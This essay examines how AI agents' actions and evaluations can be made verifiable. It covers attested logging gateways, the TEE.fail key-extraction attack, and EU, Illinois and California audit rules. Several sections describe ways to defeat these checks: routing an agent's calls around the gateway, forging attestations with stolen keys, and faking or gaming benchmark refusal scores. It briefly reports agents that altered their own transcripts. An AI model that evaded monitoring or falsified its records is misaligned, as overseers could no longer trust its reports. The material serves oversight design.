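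*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a page on PyPI, the main repository of Python software, summarizes the specification and includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. The refund shop could use this record almost unchanged. Most of the record's parts follow existing standards.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The time of issue and the signer's public key | EAT, a format for attestation claims |
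| Agent | A name for the running program | SPIFFE |
| Model | Supplier, name, version and a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for lists of components |
| Hardware | The type of chip and its measurement of the software | EAT |
| Policy | A hash of the rules and whether they were in force | None listed |
| Tool calls | The number of calls and a hash of their transcript | MCP or A2A, protocols for agents |
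| Build | How the publisher built the software | SLSA |
| Verdict | Who judged the hardware evidence, and the result | EAR |
| Public log | A link to an entry in an append-only log | SCITT |

PyPI's summary overstates what can be checked when it describes every field as independently verifiable. The example names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic does not publish those weights, so an outsider cannot compute the hash and can only compare it with one that Anthropic supplies. The example also has an issue time in June 2025 but links to a log entry from June 2026. This is probably a mistake, but a record with a wrong date can still carry a valid signature.

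The verdict field needs similar care. In the example, a "trust authority" has judged the hardware evidence and marked it "affirming", so an auditor who reads only that word is relying on the authority's check. Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, proposes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that anyone should be able to produce TRACE evidence for free, while vouching for it at scale becomes a commercial service. He acknowledges that this would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid.

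### The gateway that signs the record

OPAQUE's design puts the signing in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The reference program, cMCP, takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes how the current version works:

1. Before accepting any calls, the gateway measures its own code, rules and settings, and the chip includes this measurement in its attestation.
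2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
4. At the end of the session, it signs a record with a key that stays inside the protected hardware. An operator can choose to have it sign a record for every call instead.

This addresses a weakness in Dai and colleagues' ledger, which the operator could rewrite even though it was kept outside the harness. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) raises the same objection to logs signed with an ordinary software key. With cMCP on suitable hardware, the shop's administrators should not be able to reach the signing key. They also could not replace the approved refund rules without changing the hash in the record.

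The auditor still has to read the settings. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it through, so the shop could issue an unapproved $900 refund even with the right rules and a genuine attestation. The program can also run in a software mode, which produces a signed receipt that is not backed by hardware. When hardware is used, the level of protection depends on the type. Except on Azure's confidential machines, the automatic setting checks for a TPM, a security chip that the documentation rates "Medium", before it checks for the AMD and Intel protections rated "High".

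A larger gap is that some calls may never reach the gateway. If the agent has the payment processor's password and an open network connection, it can send money directly, and the session's record will still verify. The shop could also withhold a whole session's record. A public log of sessions would make this harder to hide, but in July 2026 Siddique described that feature as still in progress. The tools are also outside the protected hardware, so a false delivery report from the shop's order database would enter the process unchecked.

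Siddique states several of these limits himself. An attestation does not show that the policy was the right one, and it assumes that no attacker has physical possession of the machine.

OPAQUE's publicity is less careful. In the company's announcement (OPAQUE, 2026), its chief executive claims that TRACE can prove what AI models and agents "actually did", and the announcement cites the attack on Hugging Face to show why the standard is needed. A record that the agents couldn't alter would have helped Wijk and colleagues, who had to work with transcripts that some agents had altered. But the entries for individual calls in the newer record contain only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. The investigators would have learned little about an attack from a long list showing that commands were permitted but not what the commands were. They would also have wanted protection against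 OpenAI, which ran the system, and the assumption about physical possession matters most in that case.

### Keys from fully updated machines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors, called trusted execution environments (TEEs). SecurityWeek explains that the attacker needs physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device uses off-the-shelf electronics and costs less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000.

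The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the device reads only scrambled data. But the encryption is deterministic: the same data and key always give the same result. Suppose the processor stores the number 5 and it appears in memory as 83. If 83 appears again in the same place, an observer knows that the same number has returned, without knowing that it is 5. Enough such clues can expose a secret key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces TEE.fail and two other physical attacks to this choice of encryption. The other two, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared shortly before TEE.fail and affected machines with an older type of memory.

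The results differ between manufacturers, and the differences matter for a TRACE record.

| Hardware | What TEE.fail obtained | What someone could do to a TRACE record |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's TDX and SGX | Keys that sign attestations | Have unapproved software pass as an approved gateway |
| AMD's SEV-SNP | Keys in use inside a protected virtual machine | Sign false records, if the gateway's own key is among them |
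| Nvidia's protected GPUs | A way to misuse the stolen attestation keys | Claim protection for a model that ran without it |

The last column is an inference from how TRACE works, since the researchers did not attack TRACE itself. Siddique writes that TEE.fail took attestation keys from both AMD and Intel systems. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers make the narrower claim that they extracted cryptographic keys from both, "including in some cases secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes attestation keys being stolen only from Intel's TDX and SGX.

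The distinction gives AMD's customers limited reassurance about the refund log, because the gateway's signing key also has to be in protected memory while in use. A thief who obtained that key could sign a record without the $900 refund, and the key would still have a genuine attestation from the chip. A stolen attestation key is worse because the thief could use it to forge attestations for any number of new gateways, none of which would have to run in protected hardware.

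An Nvidia GPU in protected mode works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The researchers showed that someone with stolen attestation keys could run GPU workloads outside this protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. A customer could then send private prompts, or a developer secret model weights, to a machine whose operator can read them. An auditor checking which model ran would have no reason to suspect anything.

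### When the suspect owns the machine

Intel and AMD both published advisories. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that the attack worked but plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel does not plan one either.

This position is reasonable for the first customers of these products. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about malicious software, other tenants and administrators who log in remotely. It can usually rely on the cloud company to keep strangers with electronic equipment out of the building. Encryption that gave a different result each time it encrypted the same data would resist this kind of attack, but it needs extra memory and slows every access, which the bank might not want.

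Attestation is much weaker as evidence against the machine's owner. If the refund shop runs the gateway in its own server room, it can open the server without breaking in. So can an AI developer that attests to its own conduct from its own data centre. For either of them, $1,000 is a small price for the ability to rewrite the evidence, although they would also need staff with the right skills and would risk one of them exposing the scheme.

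Renting a server from a cloud company helps only if the auditor knows that the evidence came from that server. A verifier normally accepts any genuine, up-to-date chip from the manufacturer. The shop could rent a well-guarded cloud machine for show, buy a second server, extract its key and sign the records with that key. The auditor would see a valid signature from a genuine Intel processor and could easily assume that the processor was in the cloud company's building.

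### A theft that nobody reports

Firmware updates can repair some failures of protected hardware. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. It also lists a flaw Google found in how AMD processors checked updates to their internal code, which could have let an attacker load a malicious update. Manufacturers can fix problems like these and give the repaired firmware a new version number. AMD derives a chip's attestation key partly from this number, so a repaired chip has a new key, and verifiers can refuse the old one.

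None of this removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. The machines were already fully updated, and the deterministic encryption is part of the processor. An owner who extracted a key before an update could extract the new one afterwards.

The manufacturer can also revoke a single chip's key, but only if it learns that somebody extracted it. DigiNotar and DigiCert, as victims of the break-ins that endangered their keys, had some reason to investigate. A shop that has extracted a key from its own server has a strong reason to hide it. The chip continues to work normally, and the forged attestations carry valid signatures from a genuine key.

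Suppose the shop bought its server on day 1, the disputed refund happened on day 5, and a former employee reveals on day 40 that the shop had extracted the key. The usual cutoff is the last moment when the key was known to be safe. Here it would fall before day 1, because the shop could have opened the server as soon as it arrived. An outside timestamp shows that an attestation existed on day 5, but not whether the chip or the shop signed it. The auditor has to set aside every attestation from the server, including the genuine ones, unless other evidence supports it.

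TRACE's public log would still limit the damage. If the shop had to send each record to the log as soon as the session ended, it could not wait for a customer to complain and then falsify the record. It would have to decide to hide the $900 refund at the time and keep the false record consistent with everything that followed. That makes a cover-up harder, particularly when the payment processor has its own list.

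Revocation is also difficult for records that people can check offline, because a checker who contacts nobody cannot learn that a key was revoked last week. PyPI's summary of TRACE presents never having to contact the issuer as an advantage, and it does not explain how to revoke a key. The options listed for cMCP's verification command include an expected policy hash, a maximum age and a set of trusted keys, but no list of revoked keys. The program might look for such a list automatically. If it does not, the auditor has to consult the chip maker's list herself. Otherwise, a false record could pass, as Nikon's pug image did in programs that never looked up its certificate.

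By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours. This limit stops someone from reusing an older attestation, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the chip's attestation key from signing a new one.

Records may also outlast the security of their signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures in TRACE's example and in cMCP. The Technology Innovation Institute says it is contributing signatures and other methods designed to resist such a computer, which would help companies that must keep records for many years. Stronger signatures would still not protect against an owner who copies the key from the machine.

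### Tying the evidence to a building or a second manufacturer

The trick with the second server fails if the auditor knows which chips to expect. A cloud company could publish a signed list of the processors in its data centres, each identified by its own certificate, and remove any processor that leaves. The auditor would then reject even a valid attestation if it came from a chip not on the list. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware used for Private Cloud Compute is a step in this direction, because it limits which machines a phone will accept.

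Such a list adds new trust roots. The auditor must trust the cloud company to know where its machines are, to guard them, and not to help a large customer cheat. The list is useless when the cloud company is the suspect, for example in a dispute over its own AI service. An outside inspector could seal the machines and maintain the list instead. Siddique's commercial authority would then have something to sell that the shop cannot produce for itself, though it would hold a position much like DigiNotar's.

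Another approach is to require attestations from two manufacturers, as Apple does for any component of the Google machines that could leak users' data. This works best when the two chips fail for different reasons. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD because their processors use the same kind of memory encryption, so requiring one of each would add less protection than it seems to. Pairing an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU is no better if a stolen Intel key also gets an attacker past the GPU's check.

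Wheeler gave similar advice about choosing a second compiler. For an agent's records, the second signature could come from a separate security chip that never puts its key in ordinary memory. Hardware in somebody else's building would be better still. If the shop's gateway signs each refund request and the payment processor's server signs the payment, someone who opens the shop's server gets only one of the two keys.

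### A safety benchmark inside protected hardware

Attested hardware suits evaluations of AI models because developers often do not want to hand over their models' weights, and evaluators often do not want developers to see the test questions and train on them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside protected hardware, so that the result comes with evidence of what produced it.

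Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 dangerous requests and wants to know how many a model refuses. The evaluator and the model's developer first inspect the test program and agree on its measurement. The developer then sends the program the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends it the encrypted requests. The program runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the weights and the requests. A regulator can check that the agreed program tested those weights on those requests without having to see the weights or the requests.

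A developer that runs the test on its own machines and has extracted an attestation key could produce a misleading score in two ways. It could skip the test program and sign a refusal rate of 98% for a model that refuses 80% of the requests. Or it could forge an attestation to convince the evaluator that a machine is protected, receive the questions, and train the model to refuse exactly those. A later run on properly protected hardware would then give 98%, and every signature on that result would be genuine. Revoking the stolen key would cast doubt on the forged score, but would not show that the later score came from training on the stolen questions.

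Moving the test to the evaluator's building reverses the problem, since the evaluator could then extract a key and obtain the weights. A third party that both sides trust could hold the machine instead. Attested hardware would still help there, because only people with physical access could cheat, rather than everyone who could log in.

The evaluator can also hold back some questions and put them to the public version of the model. If the model refused 98% of such requests, the chance of getting five or more dangerous answers to 50 new ones would be about 0.3%. Five or more dangerous answers would therefore be good evidence that the attested score does not describe the public model, whether because the developer forged the score, trained on the questions or released a different model. The comparison works only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. Filters on the public service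 normally add refusals, so they are unlikely to explain a higher rate of dangerous answers, but they could hide one.

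## Laws that require logs and auditors: the EU, Illinois and California

An operator protects its records with a hash chain, an outside witness or attested hardware only if it wants to or a customer insists. Legislatures have begun to require some record-keeping and outside checks. The European Union's AI Act makes companies log what certain AI systems do, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California will keep a register of auditors. None of these laws requires a log that an outsider could check without trusting the operator.

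### Six months of logs

The AI Act's logging rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these have uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring credit applications or filtering job applicants. Others belong to products covered by Annex I that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices. Issuing refunds is on neither list. An agent that decided which of the shop's customers could buy on credit would probably count as high-risk, so the shop might have to keep logs for that agent but not for the one in the running example.

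Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

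Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. The shop would have to keep the logs if it ran a supplier's credit agent on its own servers, but the supplier would have to keep them if it hosted the agent and held the logs.

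These duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026. According to Zhao, after this year's amendment they start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. Once the duties apply, a large company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The three articles do not specify who must write the record, so the harness can log its own actions, as it did in all sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined. They also do not require that anyone be able to detect tampering or give outsiders a right to check the log. A separate provision, Article 21, lets the authorities demand logs from a provider, but they would receive only what the provider had kept, which might be incomplete or altered.

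For most systems, the Act also leaves open which details to record. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is an exception: Article 12 requires its logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Zhao objects that the general rule does not identify the records that would settle a particular claim. A lender could log every credit decision for years and still be unable to show that a person had reviewed each refusal.

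Six months is also a short time in a dispute. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a discussion site run by the European Commission, gives the hypothetical example of someone challenging a record eighteen months after the event. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted that record a year before the challenge.

### Whether the law should name a technique

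EU product laws usually set the aim and leave the method to standards bodies. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers logging by AI systems. Neither was finished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. The European standard could matter more in law because, if the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding duty. An international standard has no such effect unless the European standards bodies adopt it.

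There are good reasons for the Act not to specify a technique. A credit scorer and a surgical robot produce different events, and legislators cannot easily rewrite a statute each time someone breaks a signature scheme. The field is also unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, but reports that the practices and evidence behind the ten vary considerably in maturity. And a system can use a legally required technique and still keep false records. If Article 12 had required a hash chain, all 28 records that Dai and colleagues got aider to falsify would have complied.

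The post on the Commission's site argues the opposite. People consult these records mainly when they have stopped trusting the operator, and a longer or more detailed log does not help then, because it is still the operator's account of its own behaviour. The post therefore calls for a signed receipt for every action, in a published format, and a checking program that shares no code with the program that made the receipts. Each receipt carries a sequence number, so an auditor who finds numbers 0 and 2 knows that number 1 is missing.

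Separate checking software is an improvement for an auditor who would otherwise have to trust the operator's own tool. The sequence numbers achieve less than the post claims because, like a hash chain, they cannot reveal an action that the harness never recorded. Article 12 requires only automatic recording, so treating it as already requiring proof that nothing is missing, as the post does, is a generous reading.

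Help Net Security's article goes further and overstates the problem by saying that a log someone could silently alter has no value as evidence. Companies rarely forge evidence against themselves, so an editable log that shows an unapproved $900 refund is good evidence that the refund happened, though the log is weak evidence when the shop offers it in its own defence. Both authors also build tools that sign agents' actions, which gives them an incentive to read the Act as calling for such tools.

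A standard could require a result rather than a specific technique. It might require that someone outside the operator be able to detect later changes to the log, and that the operator identify an outside record that others can use to check whether the log is complete. An operator could meet the first requirement with a witness or a time-stamping service and the second with a payment processor's list. Without such a rule, a company could follow Article 12 exactly and still have no evidence to show someone who doubts its word.

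### An auditor whom the developer hires

Illinois requires annual outside audits of AI companies rather than regulating their logs. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Anthropic also supported it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Mondaq calls the audit requirement the first of its kind, but WTOP News reports that New York already required a single audit when a developer became large enough. If so, only the requirement to repeat the audit every year is new.

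The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The refund shop would not qualify, but its model supplier might.

Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. (WTOP News gives the second figure as $1 million.) The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful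 human oversight, or evading control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for whistleblower protection and a compulsory filing with the state. The duties to publish a framework and be audited start a year later.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but doesn't need a licence or the state's approval.

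The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may forbid taking notes or making copies. These restrictions make it harder to steal trade secrets or details of a dangerous model, but they could also leave the auditor with few working papers. A second auditor who wanted to check the first one's conclusions would then have to ask the developer for the evidence again.

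The audit covers compliance with the part of the Act on frameworks and public statements. Each developer writes its own framework, so the auditor will largely be checking whether the company did what it promised. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights, but it does not set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. A developer whose framework promises little could therefore get a clean report by following it.

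The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in a different part of the Act. The auditor would have to examine the developer's process for responding to incidents, one of the ten subjects, but not necessarily whether every report arrived on time. This omission is strange because the Act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal regime instead only if that regime's audits cover incident reporting.

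TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, because the auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" and which deviations were "material", and the generally accepted auditing standards she must follow come from financial auditing. Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard that Zhao borrows from, a practitioner checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. An auditor could reasonably reject a framework that promised only "appropriate" safeguards as too vague to test. But financial auditors also decide what is material, and their field has dealt with the problem by writing better criteria.

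### What Illinois will see of the report

The auditor's report must describe the audit methods, the kind of information reviewed, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

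The developer itself may cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. Illinois does not require the auditor to declare, as Wijk and colleagues did, that the cuts hid nothing important, so readers will have to rely on the developer's description.

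Even the officials may see only a redacted report, because the Act gives them access on request but "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a court.

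A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. Its whistleblower rules bind developers, so an auditor's employee who saw a colleague ignore a problem would have to rely on other laws for protection.

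### California's register

California has rules for auditors but does not require anyone to have an audit under them. Two bills became law on September 9, 2026. The text of the first is in the news organisation CalMatters' database of state legislation (*AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency to check the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI.

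To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, any certifications it holds, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The listed requirements don't include an examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. People will therefore be able to use the register to identify an auditor and complain about it, but not to judge whether it is any good.

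AB 1405's rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not assess a system that it helped to design or run, and may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they may apply as soon as it ends.

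The report must list any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. This comes close to a residual-trust statement. It would be more useful if other people could read it, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company. She must also keep her supporting documents for ten years.

The companion law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), lets the same agency designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on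 its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

One earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later one would have had courts presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Another draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits. The enacted law leaves the agency to develop criteria for the verification organisations, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.

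| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, under this law | Nobody |
| Who appoints and pays the auditor | The developer | Not specified, but the audited company may pay | Not specified, but the assessed company may pay |
| What the auditor may see | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No right of access, but the report must disclose gaps | No right of access |
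| Who admits and removes auditors | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | The same agency |
| What the public can read | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The criteria for designation |

Federal policy adds little that anyone could enforce. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary.

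### Enron's auditor

Illinois names nobody to check the auditor. In California, anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. Neither state plans routine inspections, so a careless audit will probably go unnoticed until something goes wrong or an insider complains.

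Financial auditing in the United States once worked in much the same way. Accountants needed licences and followed professional rules, and the large firms reviewed one another. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years while Enron hid debts and overstated its profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When regulators began asking questions in October 2001, Andersen's staff shredded many Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

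A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, would not have solved this problem. Even with a fixed fee, Andersen had a strong reason to please Enron, which could take its $52 million a year in business elsewhere. Illinois also forbids a "financial interest" between the two parties but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. California's broader wording covers any business relationship likely to impair the auditor's independence and would be easier to apply to a case like Andersen's.

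Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and put a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A firm that audits companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which inspects it every year if it audits more than 100 of them and otherwise at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory charge on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

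### What a deficiency rate measures

The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. An audit has this kind of deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. If the refund auditor accepted the shop's own copy of the payment processor's list, an inspector could call her work deficient even if the copy was accurate.

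These rates therefore don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. They don't mean that 39% of all audits were deficient either, because inspectors choose many of the audits for their apparent risk and look closely at only parts of each. A falling rate might mean that auditors have improved, or that inspectors picked easier cases or became more lenient. Inspectors also depend largely on the auditor's working papers, which might look sound even if the company deceived its auditor with well-made forgeries.

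Despite the rates' limits, outsiders can use them to see how often an auditor's evidence fell short when someone independent examined it. Neither Illinois nor California will produce a comparable figure for AI audits. Complaints in California will depend partly on who knows enough to make them. Inspectors would also need working papers to read, and Illinois lets developers stop the auditor from keeping copies.

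Inspectors can fail too. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, in part because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Former board employees had helped supply the lists. KPMG's staff used them to review and improve the working papers for those audits, much as a developer could train a model on leaked test questions.

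The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board. It appoints its members, approves its budget and rules, and hears appeals against penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court, and Congress can change the law or abolish the board. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the board's work to the commission, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

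Nobody inspects Congress or the Supreme Court the way the board inspects an accounting firm, so the chain of checking ends with them. Stopping there is more justified than stopping at the auditor's own word, because these institutions have to act largely in public and no single person controls all of them.

The equivalent chain for an Illinois AI audit is much shorter. It runs from the auditor to the attorney general, who may have seen only a redacted report, and then to a court if the attorney general sues. The Act gives nobody else the right to sue.

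### Four levels of assurance

Two AI audits could reach the same verdict even if one auditor spent a week reading documents the company selected and the other spent a year examining its systems. Accountants already have terms for this kind of difference. A full audit gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material errors, while a cheaper review gives "limited assurance", meaning roughly that the accountant noticed nothing wrong.

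In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels for AI companies, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Auditors have to accept less on the company's word at each higher level.

At the lowest level, an auditor could conclude that the systems she examined were consistent with the company's claims during her visit. She would still have to trust that the company had shown her everything relevant and would not change the systems after she left. At each of the two middle levels, she should need less of that trust, because wider access and more time let her compare what managers tell her with records they did not prepare for her. At the highest level, she could conclude that the company would probably have failed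 to hide a serious violation even if it had tried. She would still depend on her monitoring equipment, the people who guard it and her colleagues' honesty.

The highest level seems unattainable with current tools. It would require evidence that stays reliable even if the owner of the machines tries to tamper with it. Hardware vulnerable to attacks like TEE.fail cannot provide that. The six-day investigation at OpenAI would rank low because OpenAI selected and supplied the evidence.

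An annual Illinois audit could fall almost anywhere on the lower part of the scale, depending on how much the developer shows the auditor and how long she stays. The Act does not require the auditor to state a level, but she must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so readers could estimate the level themselves if the developer leaves that part of the report intact.

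## Writing down what is still trusted: a worked statement for an AI evaluation

An audit report that fully describes its methods can still leave readers to work out what the auditor took on trust. Two older kinds of assurance report state part of this explicitly.

### Assumptions with names

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A product's maker publishes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions it assumes. A laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) covers Windows 2000 with one service pack and one extra fix, on eight models of computer.

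Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* repeats the target's eight assumptions, each with a short name. Under A.NO_EVIL_ADM, the administrators "are not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile". Under A.PEER, every system the computer communicates with has the same management and follows the same security rules. Under A.LOCATE, the computers are in a building that keeps strangers away from them.

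A buyer can learn from these few lines what the certificate is worth. RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) concluded that Windows 2000 was "securable" rather than secure. The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) summed up some of the conditions as "stay away from the Net, no mad admins". If the refund shop had kept its log on a certified Windows 2000 server, the auditor could have seen from A.NO_EVIL_ADM that the certificate offered no protection against an administrator who rebuilt the hash chain.

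The eight assumptions cover the product's surroundings but not the people who evaluated it. The company SAIC both prepared the security target for Microsoft and carried out the evaluation. CCEVS, the US government scheme that oversaw the work, accepted SAIC's findings as accurate. Separate teams at SAIC may have done the two jobs, but nothing in the assumptions would prompt a buyer to ask whether they did.

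A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service provider's controls, lists two further kinds of dependence. The first is complementary user entity controls, which are tasks the customer has to do for the provider's controls to work. A typical one is closing the accounts of employees who leave. The second is subcontractors whose controls the accountant did not examine. For example, a payroll company's report may exclude the controls of the cloud provider it rents servers from, in which case a careful customer asks for the cloud provider's own report.

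Some research on AI auditing also states what must still be trusted. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that an AI system follows a rule, and acknowledges that such proofs relocate trust instead of removing it. It lists what a verifier still has to trust: the mathematics, the link between the proof and the real system, and the computer that runs the scripts. If the audited company owns that computer, the verifier must again assume that the administrators are not hostile (A.NO_EVIL_ADM).

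### An invented refusal test

In this fictional example, a developer publishes the claim "the model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests" along with signed logs.

An outside laboratory wrote the requests and gave them to the developer an hour before the test on March 3. The developer's harness sent them to the model, logged the replies and signed the log. The developer's grading program labelled each reply as a refusal or a harmful answer. The developer paid an auditor, who routed all traffic between the harness and the model through a proxy on her own server.

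If readers had only the signed logs, the developer could falsify six of the seven links below without anyone's help. The fourth column gives an outside check for each link. All of these checks took place except the second auditor's.

| Link | What readers trust | Who could falsify it alone | Independent path | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | The requests are a fair test, and the model did not train on them | The laboratory or the developer | The laboratory sends 100 new requests to the public service | Withdraw the score and test again with new requests |
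| Model identity | Customers get the model that took the test | The developer | The same 100 requests | Limit the claim to the tested model |
| Harness | It sends each request unchanged and records the real reply | The developer, or anyone who can alter a package the harness uses | The auditor's proxy, as a second writer | Call the result "undecidable", repair the harness and repeat the test |
| Log | No reply is missing | The developer | The proxy's record | Count each missing reply as a harmful answer |
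| Signing key | Only the harness used it | The developer or a thief | A witness that received the log's checkpoint that evening | Replace the key and keep only what the checkpoint covers |
| Grader | It recognises harmful answers | The developer | Two outsiders regrade 200 of the 980 refusals | Regrade every reply and correct the score |
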